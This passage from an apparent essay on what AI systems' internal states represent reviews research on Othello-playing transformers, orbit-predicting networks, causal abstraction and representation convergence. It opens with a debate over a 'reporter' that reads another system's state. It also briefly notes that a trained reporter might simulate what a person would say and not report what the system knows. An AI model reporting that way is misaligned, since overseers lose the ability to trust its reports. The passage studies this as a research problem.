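Other critics said that repetition can't create information. If the original examples settle a new case, a good method could have answered it straight away, and if they don't, labelling it doesn't help. The defenders agreed that repetition looks absurd, since they meant to show that the guarantees lead to an absurd result. But they thought it was unclear how much information a set of examples contains.

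Critics also doubted that a method could be free of mistakes. If it mislabels one in every 1,024 new cases and adds half a million of them, we should expect about 500 wrong labels, which each later round treats as true. A method whose confidence falls as it moves away from the examples would avoid the paradox, but it would no longer give an absolute guarantee.

The most important reply for reference is that a reporter needn't answer every question. If a machine takes the diamond apart and rebuilds it atom by atom, the reporter can report that the case is ambiguous. A planning system can choose only plans after which the diamond is clearly still there, so nobody has to settle every ambiguous case in advance.

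The defenders answered that recognising the ambiguous cases also requires knowing what people care about. A mirror image of a diamond is still a diamond, because the crystal has no left-handed and right-handed forms. If a surgical robot turned a dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule, all its organs would look healthy, but it would starve because it couldn't digest ordinary food. The geometrical change is the same in both cases, and someone who had never heard of left-handed and right-handed molecules wouldn't have labelled any examples that separate them.

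This example shows that similarity to the training cases isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the reporter needs a complete model of human values. It could draw on the fact that dogs need to eat. For most purposes, it would be enough for the reporter to detect that a change affects something people might care about and stop there. This requirement is weaker than the argument's, but nobody has shown how to guarantee that a reporter meets even this one from a limited set of examples.

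### What a shared variable would guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorem offers some hope for diamonds, because a diamond's crystal structure may be a natural latent. We can recognise that structure from almost any chunk of the stone.

But the theorem applies only if the theories make the same predictions, which is a serious restriction here. A theory without isotopes predicts that all perfect diamonds have the same density at a given temperature, and a theory with isotopes doesn't. The programmers would have to apply the theorem only to observations on which the theories agree, such as how diamonds scratch glass or what they produce when they burn. Even then, a reporter trained on the vault could still simulate a person, since the theorem doesn't provide a way to extract the structure from the new model.

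The proportion of carbon-13 is also about the same throughout a typical stone, so once we can measure isotopes, chunks of the stone share that information too. A single natural latent would have to combine it with the crystal structure. Eisenstat's theory of condensation could keep the two as separate variables, which would make it easier for the program to find the crystal structure and ignore the isotopes, if its programmers wanted that. An engineer buying diamond for its heat conduction would want both variables.

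## Neural networks trained on board games and orbits: what internal states stand for

The designers of the diamond vault couldn't be sure what their reporter would learn to read from another system's internal state. Researchers who interpret real neural networks have a similar problem, but they have a complete low-level description of the system, which nobody has for a flower or a diamond. A neural network is a long calculation on numbers. Training sets some of these numbers, the weights, which then stay fixed. The network computes the others, the activations, layer by layer for each input. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out every weight and activation, and the demon could add nothing about the network itself. If low-level facts alone determine what a system's internal states represent, we should be able to see it in neural networks.

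### Reading the board from the activations

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with four discs on the central squares, leaving 60 squares to play on.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) numbered those 60 squares and wrote each game as a list of numbers. They trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next number in a list. The network never received the rules, a picture of the board or the colours of the discs. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, it made an illegal top prediction only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. A second network,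 trained on a much smaller set of championship games, made illegal predictions about 5 per cent of the time.

Memorisation can't explain this. Li and colleagues retrained the network without any game that opens with C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to recover the board from the activations. For each square, a probe takes the 512 activations after one layer and classifies the square as black, white or empty. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class and outputs the class with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways. Classifying every square as empty would give an error rate of 47 per cent. The lowest error rates for any layer were as follows.

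| Probe | Network with random weights | Network trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

When the network's weights were random, the nonlinear probe did barely better than the linear one (first column). This is evidence against the idea that a flexible probe could work out the board from the moves without help from the network's training.

A successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about the board. To test whether this information affects the predicted moves, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one square, then let the calculation continue. They counted the moves the network wrongly included or left out, compared with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the change to 0.12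 with it. For another 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network's predictions depend on the activity the probe found.

### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. The accuracy of these probes reached 99.6 per cent. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" never exceeded 75 per cent, roughly what a probe would score by recognising every empty square and guessing the colours of the rest.

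The labels "mine" and "yours" carry the same information as "black" and "white" if we know whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't convert one set into the other. Let s be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for a disc that is yours, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black when s and t are equal. A linear probe computes as + bt + c, and no fixed a, b and c make this positive for every black disc and negative for every white one.

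- For black discs, a + b + c and −a − b + c must both be positive. Adding them gives 2c > 0.
- For white discs, a − b + c and −a + b + c must both be negative. Adding them gives 2c < 0.

No value of c satisfies both. So a linear probe for colour fails even when the activations contain both s and t.

Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's predictions by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations. Changing a square from "yours" to "mine" this way left an average of 0.10 errors, slightly fewer than with Li and colleagues' slower method. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our preconceptions onto a network. People see black and white discs, but "mine" and "yours" make sense for a game in which both players follow the same rules.

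The way the network works gives some reason to say that its states stand for "mine" instead of "black". Some of its attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier moves, attend only to one player's moves, and they switch players each turn. But Nanda and colleagues also imagine a harder case, in which a network calculates gravity and one neuron's activation is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. Since Newton's law uses the square, they think the second description might be more natural, and that what counts as a natural feature may depend on who is looking.

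It is also unclear how much the network's play depends on a complete internal board. From about move 30, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. With few empty squares left, the network may be able to find legal moves from simpler clues. But editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these late positions, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network uses several methods at once.

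Later evidence is mixed. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game. They matched the models' features to the board without supervision, reporting up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar features. Other researchers examined an Othello network and found what they called a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules with no coherent model of the board.

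### Another game with the same weights

Even if "C5 is mine" is the best reading of some pattern of activity, that reading assumes that the numbers in the training data stand for squares on an Othello board. In Li and colleagues' numbering, C5 is 21 and C6 is 22, so a game that begins "21, 22" starts with Black at C5 and White at C6. But the same list of numbers also describes legal games under other assignments of numbers to squares.

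| Key | What "21, 22" describes | What "21 is mine" means after these moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Black plays C5, White plays C6 | Black has a disc on C5 |
| Board turned by 180 degrees | Black plays F4, White plays F3 | Black has a disc on F4 |
| Colours swapped | White plays C5, Black plays C6 | White has a disc on C5 |
| Lamps | Ann lights lamp 21, Bob lights lamp 22 | Lamp 21 shows Ann's colour |

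In the second row, the starting position looks the same after a half turn, so every legal game remains legal. In the third row, White moves first and the four central discs change colour. In the last row, Ann and Bob have 64 lamps and a rule book that lists which lamp numbers form lines.

Training adjusts a network's random starting weights to fit lists of numbers. If two people used the same lists in the same order, with the same starting weights and settings, they would get the same final weights, even if one had recorded Othello games and the other had recorded lamps. The weights and activations alone therefore can't show whether the network's states are about Othello or lamps. Putnam argued similarly that what words refer to can be permuted without changing which sentences are true.

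This leaves far fewer possible interpretations than Putnam's argument did. There are about 8 × 10⁸¹ ways to assign 60 numbers to 60 squares, and nearly all of them would make the training games illegal. Only four rotations and reflections of the board, including leaving it unchanged, preserve the starting position. All the keys in the table give the same lines and the same classification of positions as empty, mine or yours. "Mine" is also a better label than "black" here because it stays correct when we swap the colours.

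If the network's states stand for discs rather than lamps, the reason must lie outside the network, as with water on Earth and Twin Earth. On a causal theory of reference, what the states stand for depends on where the training data came from. The championship games came from people putting discs on boards. But a program generated the 20 million random games without any discs, and the numbers in those games trace back to entries in the program's memory. Its programmers meant these entries to stand for squares, and perhaps that is enough to settle the reference. Someone could also say that the states stand only for the structure that all the keys share.

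### A network that predicts orbits

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and his method predicted the planets' positions very well. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also makes apples fall and causes tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned this force.

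They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a star and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about two million kilometres wide and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next bin. The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly.

Vafa and colleagues studied the network's inductive bias, the way it extrapolates from a few examples, rather than relying on an ordinary probe. If several different descriptions of the state can be recovered from the same activations, a probe can't show which one the network uses. They made 100 small datasets in which the correct output was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and trained a copy of the network a little further on each. If the network extrapolates from Newton's variables, moments with similar values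 of those variables should get similar outputs, whichever function it has just learned. Often they didn't, and moments with very different values often got similar outputs.

They then trained the network further to predict gravitational force. With 1 per cent of the true force vectors for our solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to describe its predictions. The correct law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, including

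F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law for all five samples. They conclude that the network behaves as if it used different rules of thumb for different data.

The strange formulas are weaker evidence than they seem, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions are bad, and that formula may just fit their errors. The failure to predict the forces is the more important result.

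Another difficulty is that the training data contain little information about a planet's mass. The force on a planet of mass m at distance r from a star of mass M is GMm/r², so its acceleration is GM/r², which doesn't depend on m. A heavy planet and a light one can therefore follow the same path under different forces. The simple method used for comparison received the masses directly. To reduce this problem, Vafa and colleagues scaled the force vectors in each system, which removes the planet's mass, and gave the network two true values from each test system when they tested force sizes. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, but its formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

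The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling such a model a foundation model, since the term usually means a large model trained on a lot of data for many uses. Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025. For each of five simulated systems, they gave the models ten of the 450 true force sizes and asked them to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, but the instructions didn't say that the numbers were forces.

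### Kepler's variables or Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), the main reply to Vafa and colleagues, attributes the network's failure to the bins. The network starts with a random set of numbers for each bin, so it would have to learn from its training data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that the best linear readout of each true coordinate explained 86 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.86). This was enough for a rough map but blurred a circular orbit into a cloud, and a network can't calculate an inverse-square force without accurate distances.

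Liu and colleagues gave a new network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the positions during training so that the network learned to handle its own small errors, and they varied how many earlier positions it received.

| What a linear probe recovers | From a network given the last 2 positions | From a network given the last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | R² about 0.999 | R² about 0.9 |
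| Size and shape of the ellipse | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.998 |

The first network is called Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise. A design choice made different quantities easy to read from the two networks' internal states, although both networks had learned from the same kind of orbits. Force was not the best candidate for what the Keplerian network's states represent, even though Newton's law had produced all the orbits.

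The high score for force in the Newtonian network needs some caution. Over a short time step Δt, the acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position)/Δt².

For a circular orbit of radius 1 with GM = 1 and a time step of 0.2, as in Liu and colleagues' simulations, the formula gives an acceleration of 0.997, and the true value is 1. A network that accurately predicts the next position from the last two therefore has everything needed to recover the force by addition and subtraction. The same would be true of an enormous table of orbits. This doesn't explain the whole result, because a linear probe also recovered the *size* of the force, which isn't a linear function of its components. But the star's mass was the same in every simulation, so the result doesn't show that the network had learned how gravity depends on mass.

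Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers must know what to look for when they use a probe. The two descriptions are also closely related, since a planet's position and velocity at one moment determine its ellipse, given the star's mass. Both networks may contain the information needed for either description.

### Othello boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied their test to Othello. They randomly assigned 0 or 1 to each board, further trained copies of a network on 100 examples each, and checked their outputs on other move sequences. Sequences that lead to the same board should get the same output, and sequences that lead to different boards should often get different outputs.

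On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first requirement and 0.62 on the second. A transformer without any Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained transformer was particularly likely to treat two boards alike when they had the same legal moves, scoring 0.46 at distinguishing such boards and 0.63 at distinguishing boards whose legal moves differed. When another type of network was trained to reconstruct the board, its mistaken boards often had exactly the right legal moves.

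This is a serious challenge to the view that the network's state stands for the complete board, since training rewards only the prediction of moves. But the random labels make the test rather unfair. Boards that differ in one square get unrelated labels, even though a network that tracks individual squares would naturally give them similar outputs. Othello training helped a great deal with questions that depend on the board in simple ways. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to judge which colour had more discs, the one with Othello training was right 96 per cent of the time, and the one without it 75 per cent.

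### What it means for a network to run an algorithm

Li and colleagues changed one square and checked whether the network's predictions changed as the rules of the game require. Causal abstraction uses this kind of test to define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm.

1. Write the algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for calculating each one from earlier ones.
2. Choose a map that translates the network's activations into values of these variables.
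3. Run the algorithm on one input, but replace one variable with the value it has for another input. Make the corresponding replacement in the network's activations.
4. If the network's output matches the algorithm's for every such replacement, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

In practice, researchers report the percentage of replacements for which the outputs match.

A network could use different algorithms to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. One algorithm calculates "a or b" and "a and b", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another calculates "only a" and "only b", and outputs 1 if either is true.

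| Inputs a, b | a or b | a and b | Only a | Only b | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can test the first algorithm by running it on the inputs 1, 1 with "a and b" set to 0, its value for the inputs 0, 0. This changes the output from 0 to 1. The network's output should change in the same way when someone copies the activations that supposedly stand for "a and b" from its run on 0, 0 into its run on 1, 1.

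Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to search every possible explanation of certain kinds. They tested two candidate algorithms. Both matched the network perfectly, and each matched in more than one place. They also found many circuits, which are parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations.

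Some of these differences might only be relabellings. If we read high activity in a neuron as "neither a nor b" instead of "a or b", and change the next rule to suit, the calculation stays the same. But the two algorithms in the table differ in more than their labels. The first gives its intermediate variables the same values for inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0, so those values don't distinguish which input was 1, while the second algorithm's values do. The network's activations could contain both sets of variables, but then calling either one the algorithm the network runs is misleading.

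Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Any explanation that works is enough for someone who only wants to predict or control the network. But the two algorithms assign different contents to the same network, which is a problem for someone who wants to know what its states represent.

### When any algorithm fits

The definition doesn't limit how complicated the map in step 2 can be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a limit, any network matches any algorithm, under assumptions they consider fairly weak. Two of these assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that in each layer, every possible output has some activations that lead to it.

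A toy example shows the basic idea. Suppose a neuron with random weights has these activations:

| Inputs | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | −0.20 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 1.60 |

All four numbers are different, so a map can label each one 0 or 1 independently. There are 16 such maps, and one of them makes the neuron stand for XOR. Only eight of them use a single cut-off, with one label above it and the other below. These eight include "a and b" but not XOR, because the labels for XOR alternate along the row.

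Sutter and colleagues got similar results in experiments. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With flexible maps, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for this task on 100 per cent of the replacements. Presumably the match came from the maps, which were trained. Small trained models that couldn't do the task matched the algorithm too.

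So we learn almost nothing about what a network's states represent from knowing only that some map exists. We learn more when we restrict the map, and the usual restrictions have different justifications.

- Each variable has its own group of neurons. This is easy to check and treats neurons as the network's natural parts. Researchers have found single neurons that carry one meaningful feature, but many others respond to several unrelated things.
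- The map is linear. Nanda and colleagues suggest a reason for expecting linear features, which is that each neuron in the next layer can pick out the ones it needs by a weighted sum. But networks also contain nonlinear steps, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts have nonlinear representations.
- The map is simple. This excludes arbitrary labels, but they find no principled way to trade simplicity against accuracy.

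Lewis faced the same problem with words and took his privileged vocabulary from physics. For a network, the calculations its layers perform are a more relevant standard than our convenience. But in the Othello results, whether a feature counts as linear still depends on whether we describe a disc as "black" or as "mine".

Another sensible check is to compare the trained network with one that has random weights, as Li and colleagues did for their probes. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progresses, simpler maps are enough for a perfect match. This is a real difference between networks, although an unrestricted definition of causal abstraction doesn't capture it.

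Restricting the map makes the claim non-trivial again but doesn't guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues considered only maps that assign groups of neurons to variables, and they still found several perfect matches for their two algorithms.

### Whether networks converge

If separately trained networks all ended up with the same representation, it would be harder to regard that representation as an artefact of how someone chose to read it. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is starting to happen. As image models and language models get larger, the distances between items in their representations become more similar. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality.

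Researchers have since disagreed about what "the same representation" requires. Suppose two networks place four things on a line.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Network 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The cat, dog, car and lorry each have the same nearest neighbour in both networks. The shortest set of links connecting all four is also the same, running from cat to dog to car to lorry. But the dog is nine times as far from the car as from the cat in network 1, and only twice as far in network 2. Whether the networks match therefore depends on whether we compare neighbours, links or distances.

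Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, adjusted the similarity scores for chance agreement, which can increase with model size. After the adjustment, the growth in shared neighbours remained, but the growth in centered kernel alignment, a measure that compares all the pairwise similarities at once, largely disappeared. They therefore limited the claim to local neighbourhoods.

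Two papers from autumn 2026 question that limit. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports convergence in the links that connect a whole set of items, as well as in neighbourhoods, but this convergence weakens as the comparison demands closer agreement about distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange criteria for convergence from weak to strict. They point out that Huh and colleagues make a claim at the strict end but support it with evidence from shared neighbours, which is near the weak end. Shi, Han and colleagues also show that the adjustment can make global convergence seem to disappear when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers. They leave open whether models converge globally.

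*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus about what the models converge *to*. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't settle this because of what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a network has the same activity when it receives pictures of cats and pictures of small dogs at dusk. The activity could represent cats, in which case the network is sometimes mistaken, or it could represent "cat or small dog at dusk", in which case the network is always right. A second network with the same pattern of activity would have a perfect similarity score, but the score wouldn't show which interpretation is correct. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its states in a task, which might show whether it treats its response to the dogs as a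 mistake.

Seven Othello networks developed similar board features, which is good evidence that the structure of the game shaped those features. But all seven would have developed in the same way if the same numbers in the training data had come from lamps instead of Othello games. Liu and colleagues' orbit networks show that even networks trained on the same data may not develop similar features when their designs differ.

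### When data determine the state

Another line of research examines which parts of a world model the training data can determine in principle. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) argues that it rarely makes sense to require the data to single out one model. It proposes first deciding which differences between models don't matter, and then asking whether the data determine everything else.

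*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) gives exact conditions for a simple case, in which the true state z is a list of quantities that changes according to z′ = Az + Ba, plus noise, where a is an action. Under certain assumptions about the data, a trained network recovers Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. If z consists of a position p and a velocity v in standard units, the network's two numbers might be (p + v)/√2 and (p − v)/√2. Q preserves the distances between states, so a planner can use these numbers as they are, even though neither is the position.

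One of the paper's conditions is that the share of variation we can predict in the least predictable quantity must exceed the square of that share for the most predictable one. Suppose we can predict 90 per cent of the variation in p from one step to the next, but only 50 per cent of the variation in v. If the quantities follow a bell curve, we can predict 81 per cent of the variation in p². A network that has room for two numbers and tends to store the most predictable features would then keep p and p² and drop v. The condition excludes this case because 50 per cent is less than 81 per cent.

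The actions in the data must also vary enough. Suppose the true rule is z′ = 0.5z + 0.3a, and a controller always sets a equal to z. The observed data then follow z′ = 0.8z, which the rule z′ = 0.2z + 0.6a also predicts. If the controller is switched off when z is 10, so that a is 0, the first rule gives 5 and the second gives 2. Kim (2026) makes the general point in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that being able to predict what we passively observe isn't enough to determine what would happen under other actions, unless we add assumptions or intervene.

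*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) found a similar limit in practice. LeJEPA is a training method in which a network learns to predict its own summary of what comes next. With a simulated robot arm, the summary recovered the true state up to a linear map when the arm moved randomly in all directions, but not when it moved toward goals, because the data then covered only a small part of the possible states.

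We couldn't tell from any of these results whether an Othello network's states are about discs or lamps. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* defines two models as equivalent if they differ only in ways that preserve the "relevant world-model semantics". Someone who wants a program to win at Othello can treat discs and lamps as equivalent, but an electrician who relies on the network to find out which lamps are on can't.
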